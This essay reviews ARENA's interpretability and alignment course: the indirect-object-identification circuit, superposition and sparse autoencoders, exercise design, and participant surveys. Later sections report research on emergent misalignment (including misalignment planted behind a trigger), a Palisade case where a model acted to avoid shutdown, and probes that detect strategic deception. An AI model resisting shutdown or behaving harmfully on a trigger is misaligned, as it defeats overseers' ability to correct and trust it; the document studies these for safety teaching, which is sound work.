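A student who patches in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 is an example of the case in the right-hand column. It contributes 2.99 to the logit difference, so removing it should leave about 0.57. When the notebook sets the head's output at the last position to zero, the logit difference falls only to 2.92, because other heads change their output. Head 10.7 lowers the logit difference by about 1 less than before, and head 10.10 raises it by about 0.8 more.

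### Patching a single path

Replacing a head's output changes the input to every later component. If the logit difference falls, the student can't tell whether the head affects the output directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate the two. They start from an ordinary IOI sentence and a version of it with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. To measure how a sending head affects one receiver, they then do the following:

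1. Run the model on both sentences and cache the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sending head's output taken from the three-name sentence and every other head frozen at its original output. The MLPs recompute as usual. Save the value that the receiver would now have.
3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver to the saved value, and let everything after it recompute. The change in logit difference is the effect of the sender through that receiver.

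The receiver can be the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final residual stream. The final residual stream is the simplest receiver because only the final layer norm and the unembedding come after it, so the third step amounts to computing the logits. While writing the exercises, McDougall found that path patching had many variants, some quite complicated, and so made this case the first exercise. Students can then get the freezing right before working with a receiver in the middle of the model.

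The harder cases work backwards from the output, as the researchers did. Path patching to the final stream identified heads that copy the correct name. Wang and colleagues then looked for what determined where those heads attended. They examined the heads' queries because the values seemed simply to copy whatever name the heads attended to, and the keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to contain much about the task. Four middle heads affected the queries. The researchers next looked for heads that affected the values of those four, which led them to the early heads.

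Even path patching doesn't isolate a single path, since the sender's effect can also pass through any MLPs on the way. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) similarly notes that existing methods change a set of paths that share connections, and it introduces a method that changes a single path from input to output. On IOI, this method recovered the known circuit, which is some evidence that the main findings don't depend on the original technique.

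### The circuit in GPT-2 Small

The finished circuit has seven classes of heads. The third column shows the position at which each class works and where it attends from there, in the sentence about Mary, John and the drink:

| Class | Heads | Attention | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" to first "John" | Mark the name as a repeat and point to the first copy |
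| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" to "went" | Do the same by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" to second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
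| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The evidence is stronger for some classes than for others. To test whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed names through these heads' output-value matrices and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. The name appeared there more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

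They also tested whether the S-inhibition heads carry information about which name to avoid, which position to avoid, or both. They patched in those heads' outputs from altered sentences, so that one or both kinds of information pointed to the wrong answer. Reversing the name alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, reversing the position alone lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. So these heads mostly carry information about position.

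In set 1.2, induction heads predict whatever followed the current token last time, which in this sentence would be "went". In the IOI circuit, their output unexpectedly helps show that "John" is a repeat instead. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how, and they didn't have time to check the heads' weights the way Elhage and colleagues had.

The researchers discovered the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers to check for any they had missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. They also speculate that the negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the penalty for its mistakes.

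### How complete the explanation is

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when the heads in circuit C run normally and every other head outputs its average over the three-name sentences. For the whole model M, F(M) is 3.56.

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit does the task compared with the model. The circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference, a gap |F(M) − F(C)| of 0.46.

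A faithful circuit can still leave a lot out. If a model had two separate mechanisms and either was enough, a researcher who found just one would get a perfect score. Completeness therefore asks whether the circuit and the model still match after the same damage. For every set of heads K in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. There are far too many sets to try them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but when the researchers searched for the worst sets, it reached 3.09. That is 87% of the model's original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, with no obvious pattern.

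Minimality asks whether every part of the circuit is needed. For each head v there should be some set K, not containing v, for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. All the heads passed, but some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference. Students who finish set 1.4.1 reproduce the bar chart of these results.

The researchers also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few minor ones. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. The simpler circuit did worse than the full one on the easier completeness tests and about as badly in the search for the worst sets. Someone who had measured faithfulness alone would have preferred the simpler circuit and missed the backup heads.

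A prediction based on the circuit did hold up. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the prompt, so that both names appeared twice. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The researchers acknowledged that people could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

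### The choices a replication leaves out

Students in set 1.4.1 don't choose the task, the metric or the corrupted prompts, though making these choices was a large part of the original research. A companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, calls the approach "streetlight interpretability" because the researchers looked for a behaviour they expected to be able to explain. They wanted a crisp, rule-like task and thought IOI was probably unrepresentative of what language models do. Because students are given this task, they get no practice in recognising one on which the method will fail.

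The researchers chose the wrong corrupted data at first. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over IOI sentences. Some name appears twice in every such sentence, so the average still contained the information that a name was repeated, though not which one. Removing the duplicate-token and induction heads therefore seemed to have little effect. Averaging over the three-name sentences fixed this. Students get the corrected version, which gives them no reason to suspect that the obvious choice, averaging over IOI sentences, would have hidden these two classes of heads.

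Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. The notebook's prompts differ in who gives the drink, so the method can't detect heads that recognise "Mary" and "John" as names. Swapping the order of the first two names, or replacing them with new ones, would let patching trace other information. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that corrupting a different name in IOI sentences could greatly change which parts of the model seemed to matter.

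In a simple example from StefanHex's 2023 tutorial, GPT-2 has to continue "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex" with "Hart", and two comparisons each reveal a different half of the mechanism. Changing the surname shows information moving from "Hart" to the last token at around layer 10. Changing the first "Alex" shows that by layer 4 the model has stored the first name at the position of "Hart", and that this information moves to the last token a layer or two later.

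The metric matters for similar reasons. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most, but it can improve even when a patch merely damages the model. The corrupted run gives the wrong name a much higher logit, and damage can shrink that gap. In the worked example, a patch that left the two names' logits equal would produce a logit difference of 0 and a score of 0.5. Checking the two logits separately would expose the damage.

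Nanda's notebook does leave room for some judgment. He suggests thinking through how a transformer might do the task before running anything, and warns against both having no hypothesis and clinging to a wrong one. He ends with an open question about why the backup heads change their behaviour. But he admits to "cheating somewhat" in the brainstorm because he already knew the answer, and students can now get it from a chatbot. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, now an old model, describes the circuit's main parts, though it misattributes the work to Anthropic.

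### How far patching results can mislead

The 87% figure depends on the method as well as the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices behind any such score, including whether to replace whole heads or only the connections between them, and whether to use an average activation or one from another prompt. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same choices. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing whole heads. Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes to these choices could shift the scores a great deal, and concluded that a faithfulness score partly reflects the researcher's method.

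The size of a circuit also depends on the faithfulness threshold. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used an automated method to find how many connections a model needs for IOI. A model with standard training needed 1,000 to reach 85% faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. A second model, trained to resist adversarial inputs, also needed 1,000 for 85%, but only 2,000 for 95%. The two circuits are therefore the same size at the 85% threshold, but the first is eight times as large as the second at 95%.

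The original circuit did worse on a stricter test, Redwood's causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever their explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. One of the IOI researchers later tried this and reported the results in a comment under the companion post. The model kept 50% of its logit difference on average, and 22% in a version that allowed only direct interactions between the circuit's heads. Results also varied widely between inputs. The rough division of labour among the heads remains much better supported than the claim that these heads explain most of the behaviour.

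Part of what is missing may be in the MLPs, which the researchers left alone. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task at all.

The circuit may also vary with the sentence. Researchers usually look for circuits using one narrow prompt format. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) point out that a model that handles other formats might reuse the same components, use them differently or rely on entirely different ones. Wang and colleagues suspected that the circuit varied even within their own 15 templates. The logit difference had a standard deviation of about 40%, which they couldn't explain, and they thought they had probably found only the circuit that was most active across the set.

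## How papers on superposition and newer methods became exercises

The circuit for indirect object identification leaves out the MLPs, which are hard to study partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested one explanation, superposition, in which a model represents features (properties of the input, such as "this sentence is in French") with overlapping directions. ARENA turned the paper into exercises and added others on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating the features. McDougall's written account of making the exercises shows how a paper becomes a lesson.

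### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model receives a list x of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model must squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. The model learns W and the constants b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss, added up over all inputs, is

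L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Students generate the data themselves, so they know what the true features are. Nobody knows that for a language model.

Without the ReLU, the best the model can do is keep the m most important features and drop the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on how sparse the features are, or how rarely they are active. The model still keeps only m features if they are always active, but it represents more than m as they become sparser.

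With five features and two dimensions, the directions often spread out into a pentagon, as arena-in-12-weeks' *Superposition & toy models* describes. Suppose all five vectors have length 1. Neighbours are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while the other pairs are 144° apart and have a dot product of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the outputs before adding b are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

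Setting every entry of b to −0.31 brings the two neighbours down to zero, and ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. The output is then 0.69 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. The model recovers the right feature, but its value is too low, which making the vectors longer can partly correct.

The trick fails when the wrong features coincide. If features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1, the same calculation gives

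0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0

The model has missed both active features and produced the inactive one between them. So a pentagon helps only if features are rarely active together. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, exactly one is active on 20% of inputs, and two or more on only 2.3%.

The table compares three ways to use the plane. It applies when features are equally important and each is active with a probability p so small that collisions hardly matter. Leaving out a feature then adds p/3 to the loss, because the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. For the pentagon, the vectors have a length of about 1.1 and b is −0.37.

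| Arrangement | Features represented | Expected loss | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles | 2 | 1.00p | 1 |
| Two pairs, each pointing in opposite directions | 4 | 0.33p | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.25p | 2/5 |

As features became sparser in the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, opposite pairs appeared first and more complicated shapes later. Less important features went into superposition before more important ones.

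The last column of the table is feature dimensionality, the share of a dimension that a feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. In the pentagon, the squares of the five dot products add up to 2.5, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2.5, or 0.4. The five dimensionalities add up to 2, the number of dimensions available. The measure is useful when there are too many dimensions to draw, since a cluster of features at 0.5 indicates opposite pairs and a cluster at 0.4 indicates pentagons.

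### Recovering the features

In a real model the student has the activation h but not the list x. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to work backwards. In its basic form it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The list z is longer than h, often many times longer. Its entries are called latents, and each column of W_dec, usually fixed at length 1, is the direction that one latent represents. The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises large latents, and the constant λ sets the strength of that penalty.

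The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. If an SAE's five latents already match the five directions and only feature 1 is active, latent 1 with a value of 1 reconstructs the activation perfectly, with a penalty of λ. Latents 2 and 5, at 1.62 each, would reconstruct it just as well, but with a penalty of 3.24λ. The penalty therefore favours the true explanation. It also makes the correct latent's value slightly too low, because (1 − z)² + λz is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2.

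But the penalty can't undo every collision. When features 1 and 3 are both fully active, their sum points exactly in the direction of feature 2, with length 0.62. Latent 2 alone can reconstruct that sum with a penalty of 0.62λ, while the true pair would have a penalty of 2λ. The same error therefore occurs in the SAE as in the toy model, since the compression lost the information needed to tell the two cases apart. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions have much more room, so collisions this bad should be less common there.

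ARENA's students train an SAE on the toy model and check whether its directions match the ones they know to be correct. Some latents never activate, so they receive no training signal. In the last step, students give these dead latents new weights, a technique called neuron resampling. The SAE then recovers all five features.

### What students do with a trained SAE

Set 1.3.3 moves to SAEs that other people have trained on language models. According to arena-in-12-weeks' *SAEs on real models*, ARENA insists on distinguishing features, which are properties of the data, from latents, which are directions the SAE has learned. The student has to find out whether a given latent corresponds to any feature.

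Students load an SAE with SAELens, a library that works alongside TransformerLens, and run text through the language model and the SAE. They then rebuild the dashboards that researchers use to interpret a latent, one part at a time. A dashboard lists the passages that activate the latent most strongly, how often it is active, and which next tokens it makes more or less likely. In *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*, the post that introduces the exercises, McDougall gives the example of a latent that responds to code for Django, a web framework, and strongly predicts the token "django". The latent is rarely active, but when it is, its prediction is usually correct. Another latent in the same SAE often makes a wrong token more likely. McDougall doesn't know why, but he suggests that other latents may offset this effect.

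Students also return to the indirect object task and look for latents that take part in the circuit. Those who go on to train their own SAEs learn two measures of quality. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Loss recovered is how much of the model's performance survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

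where L_zero is the loss with the activation set to zero. If the original loss is 3.0, zeroing raises it to 10 and the reconstruction gives 3.35, the SAE has recovered 95%. (These are invented figures.) The two measures pull against each other, because using more latents makes an accurate reconstruction easier.

Students have more to decide when interpreting latents than they did when finding induction heads. They have thousands of latents to choose from and can easily pick one for which ARENA has no model answer. arena-in-12-weeks recommends testing each interpretation on newly invented prompts, since a few well-chosen examples can make almost any latent look meaningful. It also suggests that each pair find one latent that neither partner can explain.

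### How McDougall turns a paper into exercises

McDougall starts with working code, such as Nanda's notebook for the indirect object task or Anthropic's public notebook on superposition. He then replicates the main results in a notebook that later becomes the exercises. For each of three exercise sets, he did most of this in one intense weekend. He writes explanations to himself between the blocks of code, and if he doesn't understand something, he works it out and adds a note.

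On the second pass he turns the notebook into exercises. He does this mainly by asking about his own replication:

- What did he have to know to write this piece of code? That becomes one of the three to six learning objectives at the start of a section.
- Which separate ideas did the code depend on? Each should get its own exercise.
- Where did he get stuck? That probably becomes a hint.
- Did he draw a diagram, or have one in mind? A tidier version goes to the students.

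Tests check the students' functions, but he wants a section to end with a satisfying result, such as a plot or some text from a model, rather than a passed test.

His first superposition exercises were little more than Anthropic's notebook with a few lines missing. One of the later changes concerned feature dimensionality. The notebook calculated it inside a function that drew a plot, so a reader could run the function and look at the picture without noticing the calculation. McDougall thought the concept was worth understanding and moved it into an exercise of its own. Schematically:

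```
Before
    plot_geometry(W):
        calculate dimensionality of each feature
        draw the plot

After
    dimensionality(W):          <- the student writes this
    test(dimensionality)
    plot_geometry(W, result):   <- ARENA supplies this
        draw the plot
```

It's a good example of the method's strengths. The student writes roughly three lines, all about the idea, and spends no time on plotting code.

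The method also has a drawback for anyone hoping to learn research judgment. McDougall says that a student's position isn't totally different from his own when he first wrote the functions, and that seems right for the code. But he also had to decide which calculations mattered, notice when he was confused and resolve the confusion himself, and the finished exercise gives students the results of that work. A hint based on his confusion saves a student an hour, but McDougall may have learned more from that hour than a student can learn from the hint.

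One early exercise, on another Anthropic paper about why a network's performance can get worse and then better again as its training data grows, left more of this work to the student. *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*, an earlier version of McDougall's post, calls it "very open-ended" because its only task is to replicate the paper, though with a lot of guidance. By October 2024 it was bonus material. The shorter introduction to superposition that McDougall recommends to most people omits it, along with the section on feature geometry, where dimensionality comes up. Open-ended work is an obvious thing to cut from a week already too short for its material.

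### Which papers he chooses

McDougall has three criteria for a good topic. It should be an active area of research, at least in the interpretability chapter. It should teach both theory and coding. And it shouldn't need much computing power.

The exercises on function vectors meet the second criterion particularly well. Researchers in David Bau's group found that a model shown a few examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, tall → short", forms an activation vector that represents the task. Adding that vector while the model processes a new word, with no examples, can make it produce the word's opposite. Students learn nnsight, a library for reading and changing activations that also makes larger models practical to study, by extracting such a vector in one run and inserting it in another. Then they adapt their code to do both in a single run. That exercise exists because McDougall was confused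 by the difference between the two approaches and drew himself a diagram. He was also working with some of the paper's authors and could ask them questions, an option students don't have.

He decided against exercises on what he calls causal tracing. He says it had been influential but was no longer a very active area. It also required carefully following an exact algorithm, contained few distinct ideas and didn't seem very satisfying to implement. The obvious model to use was Redwood's bracket classifier, a small network that checks whether brackets match, but the published analysis of it was long and depended on peculiarities of that network. Since he mentions the bracket classifier, he probably meant Redwood's causal scrubbing, a strict test on which the indirect object circuit later did badly.

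These are sensible reasons for a teacher. But ARENA skipped a method partly because it was "high on rigour", so students who learn to find circuits get less practice at showing that a circuit is wrong. The active areas ARENA prefers can also go out of fashion, and some researchers have since come to see much of the incremental work on SAEs as a fad.

### Eight new sets in 2026

ARENA says that techniques in AI safety can become obsolete within months and that its course has to keep up. In early 2026 McDougall finished eight new exercise sets, which ARENA calls its biggest expansion so far. Three are in the interpretability chapter, and five make up a new chapter called Alignment Science.

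| Set | What students do |
|---|---|
| 1.3.1 Linear probes | Train simple classifiers to detect truth and deception in activations |
| 1.3.4 Activation oracles | Use one model to answer questions about another's activations |
| 1.4.2 Attribution graphs | Map how latents affect each other and the output |
| 4.1 Emergent misalignment | Study models that became broadly harmful after narrow training |
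| 4.2 Science of misalignment | Test whether alarming behaviour has a harmless explanation |
| 4.3 Reasoning model interpretability | Find which steps in a chain of reasoning determine the answer |
| 4.4 LLM psychology and persona vectors | Measure and control a model's drift away from its usual persona |
| 4.5 Investigator agents | Build an AI that probes another for bad behaviour over a long conversation |

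An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its prompt. In one demonstration, researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without ever saying it. The model refused to reveal the word when asked, but an oracle given its activations named it. Students write the function that assembles the oracle's prompt and inserts the activations with a hook. Oracles have serious weaknesses, and *Building better activation oracles*, a report on a short project at MATS, says that they make things up and give answers too vague to be wrong. An oracle may also infer the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case it is no better than a model that reads the text.

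Attribution graphs extend circuit analysis from heads to latents. Each node is a latent, and each edge is an estimate of how much one latent contributed to another on a particular prompt. The estimate uses gradients, which measure how much the second latent would change if the first changed slightly. Students write the code that calculates the edges and prunes the weak ones before switching to circuit-tracer, a library that does both. Similarly, in set 1.1 they write a transformer before using anyone else's.

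The emergent misalignment set draws on work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who studied how training a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad advice on one subject, can make it harmful in general. They reproduced the effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, where earlier work had used one with 32 billion, and their models' answers were coherent 99% of the time, up from 67%. Both changes make the effect better suited to an exercise.

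In set 4.3, students test which sentences in a model's reasoning matter. They cut the reasoning off before a given sentence, let the model continue many times, and compare the final answers with those it reaches when the sentence stays in. If the answers change a lot, the sentence mattered. In set 4.5, students start with simulated conversations in which an AI plays a vulnerable user, then build a small version of Petri, an automated auditing tool.

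Each set takes one or two days, so the three on interpretability could take three to six days, and the teaching week has five. The eighth cohort was the first to get the new material, and its timetable had no separate week for Alignment Science. ARENA reports that participants liked the Alignment Science chapter, although some of its sets were too long to fit comfortably into a day.

### A new set in detail: linear probes

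Set 1.3.1 asks whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. Most of it replicates *The Geometry of Truth*, by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, and it goes like this:

1. Students run Llama-2-13B on short statements such as "The Spanish word gato means cat" (true) and "The Spanish word aire means silver" (false). They save the residual stream at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole claim.
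2. They plot the activations in two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. In early layers the true and false statements overlap. In middle layers they form separate clouds.
3. They build two linear probes. A probe gives each activation h a score w·h + b, and counts a high score as "true".
4. They test the probes on statements about other subjects.
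5. They add the probe's direction to the activations, or subtract it, and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to call a statement true.

The mass-mean probe sets w to the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. Logistic regression instead learns the w and b that best predict the labels, with the probability of "true" given by 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

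A two-dimensional example shows why these can disagree. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to the activation, while something unrelated, such as the topic, adds s times (1, 1), where s varies between statements and averages zero. The mass-mean direction is (1, 0), which is what truth adds, but it makes a noisy classifier. A true statement with s = −2 has the activation (−1, −2) and scores −1, so the probe marks it false. Logistic regression can learn the direction (1, −1), which cancels the topic, so every true statement scores 1 and every false one scores 0. This direction classifies better, but it isn't the one truth adds. According to arena-in-12-weeks' *Linear probes*, the two directions are much closer in the notebook. Even so, *ARENA chapter 1.3.1 · Linear Probes*, another independent guide, notes that logistic regression can classify slightly better while the mass-mean direction changes the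 model's answers more cleanly.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. arena-in-12-weeks demonstrates this with made-up data in which true statements are longer than false ones. The probe gets 100% accuracy on the training data but 0% on test data where the false statements are longer. The guide recommends keeping all statements from one template or topic on the same side of the train-test split, comparing the probe with one given only the text, and repeating the training with shuffled labels, which should bring the accuracy down to chance.

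The set then covers deception, following *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research. The paper reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one.) With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses trigger a false alarm, the probe catches 95–99% of deceptive ones. The researchers still consider this insufficient as a robust defence, and arithmetic supports this view. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 responses include 100 deceptive ones, of which the probe catches about 97. It also raises about 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its warnings are wrong.

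The last part introduces attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. Students use them to detect high-stakes requests, where the relevant signal may be spread over the whole prompt rather than concentrated at the end.

The set only loosely meets McDougall's third criterion, because Llama-2-13B needs about 26 GB of memory, which is too much for Google Colab's free GPU. The GPT-2 exercises, by contrast, run on almost any machine.

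### Whether the new sets leave more to the student

In the probing set, ARENA still chooses the model, the statements, the token to read and the kinds of probe, so students have about as little say over which experiments to run as they did with induction heads. They have to do more to interpret the results, because different kinds of evidence can conflict. A probe may classify well on one subject and badly on another, or classify well but hardly affect the model's answers, and the student has to decide what that means. arena-in-12-weeks would have one person in each pair act as the sceptic and name a possible confound before the pair accepts a result.

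McDougall has built some scepticism into the new exercises. In *New ARENA material* he singles out an exercise from the emergent misalignment set that presents a failed attempt to steer a model by adding a vector to its activations. Students have to find out what went wrong inside the model and why. This is much closer to research than filling in a function, since researchers spend a good deal of their time diagnosing failed experiments. But students know from the start that the experiment failed, whereas there was no sign of the bug in the 2021 analysis of induction heads.

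The science of misalignment set probably goes furthest in teaching research judgment. One of its two case studies is a Palisade Research experiment in which a model took steps to avoid being shut down before it had finished its tasks. The model may have wanted to survive, but it may also have misunderstood its instructions or just been, as McDougall puts it, "really dumb". Students vary the experiment to tell these explanations apart, and thinking of a harmless explanation and a way to test it is a large part of research judgment. Here too, ARENA chose a case in which it already knew there was something to find.

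McDougall has also changed his advice about AI assistance. He used to recommend working without coding assistants, but now leans towards letting people use language models to get through the material faster and complete by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Students then have to decide, before they know the subject, which parts they need to understand well enough to write themselves.

Participants in the fifth cohort worked on emergent misalignment before ARENA had any exercises on it, so they had far less guidance. For their 2025 capstone, *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues replicated the original result and extended it to smaller open models and a new kind of training data, dangerous medical advice. They also found that they could make the misalignment appear only in response to a trigger. The group of four included David Quarel, ARENA's head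 teaching assistant, but they had to choose the models, data and extensions themselves, all of which the 2026 exercises now supply.

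## Participants' ratings and final projects

ARENA judges what participants learn mainly from surveys and, less systematically, from capstone projects. Its 2025 report on the fifth cohort says that participants rated the same skills before the first day and again on the last, from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). ARENA has used this method ever since. Capstones are closer to research because they have no prewritten solutions, but ARENA has described only a few of them publicly.

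### Self-rated skill

Two of the survey questions deal with interpretability. One covers the subject as a whole, and the other asks how confident participants are at identifying circuits. In the sixth cohort, for example, ARENA found that the average rating for the whole subject rose from 3.7 to 6.1. The other recent cohorts gave similar answers:

| Cohort | Interpretability, before and after | Gain | Identifying circuits, before and after | Gain |
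|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 2.7 | 4.0 → 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 2.4 | 4.2 → 7.9 | 3.7 |
| 7.0 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.5 |
| 8.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 2.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 | 3.6 |

In every cohort, participants' confidence about circuits rose more than their overall self-rating. One likely reason is that they can compare the narrower question with something they have just done, whereas rating themselves on the whole subject means guessing how much of it they haven't seen. But "identifying circuits" is ambiguous. It could mean repeating the analysis of indirect object identification, with the task, metric and corrupted prompts supplied, or finding a circuit nobody has described. A participant could reasonably give themselves an 8 for the first and a 3 for the second.

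The most believable rating is probably the one for a more specific skill, building a one-layer transformer from scratch. In the eighth cohort, average confidence in doing this rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 participants gave themselves a 10. They had just built a transformer and checked each part of it against the real GPT-2, so they had good evidence for their ratings. The starting average of 6.6 suggests that many could nearly do it before they arrived.

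Earlier surveys used different questions. ARENA asked participants in the fourth cohort how confident they were at three interpretability tasks, and the average was 5.64 out of 7. If that scale started at 1, this is equivalent to about 8 out of 10, similar to the later scores for circuits. ARENA asked only at the end, so the gain can't be calculated. In the second cohort, O'Rourke and McDougall asked participants to rate the chapters instead of themselves. The chapter on transformers and interpretability got a median of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and structure. Reinforcement learning and training at scale each got 7 for challenge, but only 6 and 5 respectively for structure.

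The second cohort also answered the only question about independent research in ARENA's published survey results, which was whether the capstone had given them a clearer idea of what such research looks like and left them better prepared for it. Nine strongly agreed, three agreed and three were neutral. All 16 respondents agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job, 14 of them strongly, so they were a little surer of their practical skills than of their readiness for research. The research question also combines two effects that may not occur together, since a capstone may give someone a clearer idea of research by showing them how unprepared they are.

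ARENA drew a stronger conclusion from the later surveys. In its reports on the fifth, sixth and seventh cohorts, it wrote in the same words that the interpretability week had turned beginners into "competent practitioners capable of contributing to interpretability research either independently or collaboratively". The ratings don't support the word "independently". Two of those three cohorts rated themselves at about 6 out of 10, and none of the published questions were about choosing a problem or designing an experiment. ARENA left the sentence out of its report on the eighth cohort.

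### Enjoyment, and what participants valued

Participants like the course a great deal. These are average scores out of 10, along with the number of people who chose interpretability or the capstone as their favourite part:

| Cohort | Overall enjoyment | Exercises | Teaching | Favourite: interpretability | Favourite: capstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 8.3 | – | – |
| 5.0 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 8 of 28 | 8 of 28 |
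| 6.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 8 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| 7.0 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 15 of 29 | 4 of 29 |
| 8.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 9 of 26 | 3 of 26 (with careers) |

The last four cohorts rank in the same order on overall enjoyment and on the gain in confidence about circuits: seventh, fifth, sixth, eighth. Good teaching could raise both. But people who have had a good month may also rate everything more generously, including themselves, and they fill in the second survey on their last day, with the friends they have made. Four cohorts are too few to tell these explanations apart.

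The ratings also depend on how hard a subject seems. Participants in the eighth cohort initially rated themselves 3.7 in both interpretability and evaluating language models. They finished at 6.4 in interpretability and 7.3 in evaluations. But only one person chose evaluations as their favourite part, participants often found the evaluations exercises less polished, and it was the topic they thought they could have learned fastest alone. The higher final score is more likely due to an easier subject than to better teaching.

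Participants' confidence that AI safety is the right field also rose in every cohort since the fourth, by 0.4 to 1.3 points. The increase may matter a lot to someone choosing a career, but it doesn't measure skill.

ARENA also asks participants what their most valuable gain was and sorts the free-text answers into themes. In the eighth cohort, 18 of 26 people mentioned technical skills and knowledge, 12 mentioned personal connections and 5 mentioned confidence. A capstone came up only six times in 104 answers across the last four cohorts. Several participants described being able to carry out an idea. One person in the fourth cohort wrote about knowing where to start and which libraries to use "if I have a project idea", and four people in the fifth named the ability to execute a project quickly.

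In one published comment about research judgment, a participant in the fifth cohort reported gaining "a bit more research taste" and praised the chance to discuss opinions about different research paths. ARENA filed the comment under access to top researchers, so conversation seems to have helped this participant more than the exercises did.

### What the surveys leave out

ARENA tests applicants' coding during selection, but its reports describe no test of interpretability skills before the course and no skills test of any kind after it. O'Rourke and McDougall saw this as a problem in 2023 and wanted a way to measure success on open-ended exercises that didn't rely on self-reporting. To accompany the interpretability chapter, they had started a series of monthly problems in which people try to work out how a small trained model performs a task. Giving participants one of these problems before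 the course and another afterwards might have provided such a measure, because it would have tested whether they could find a mechanism without being told what to look for.

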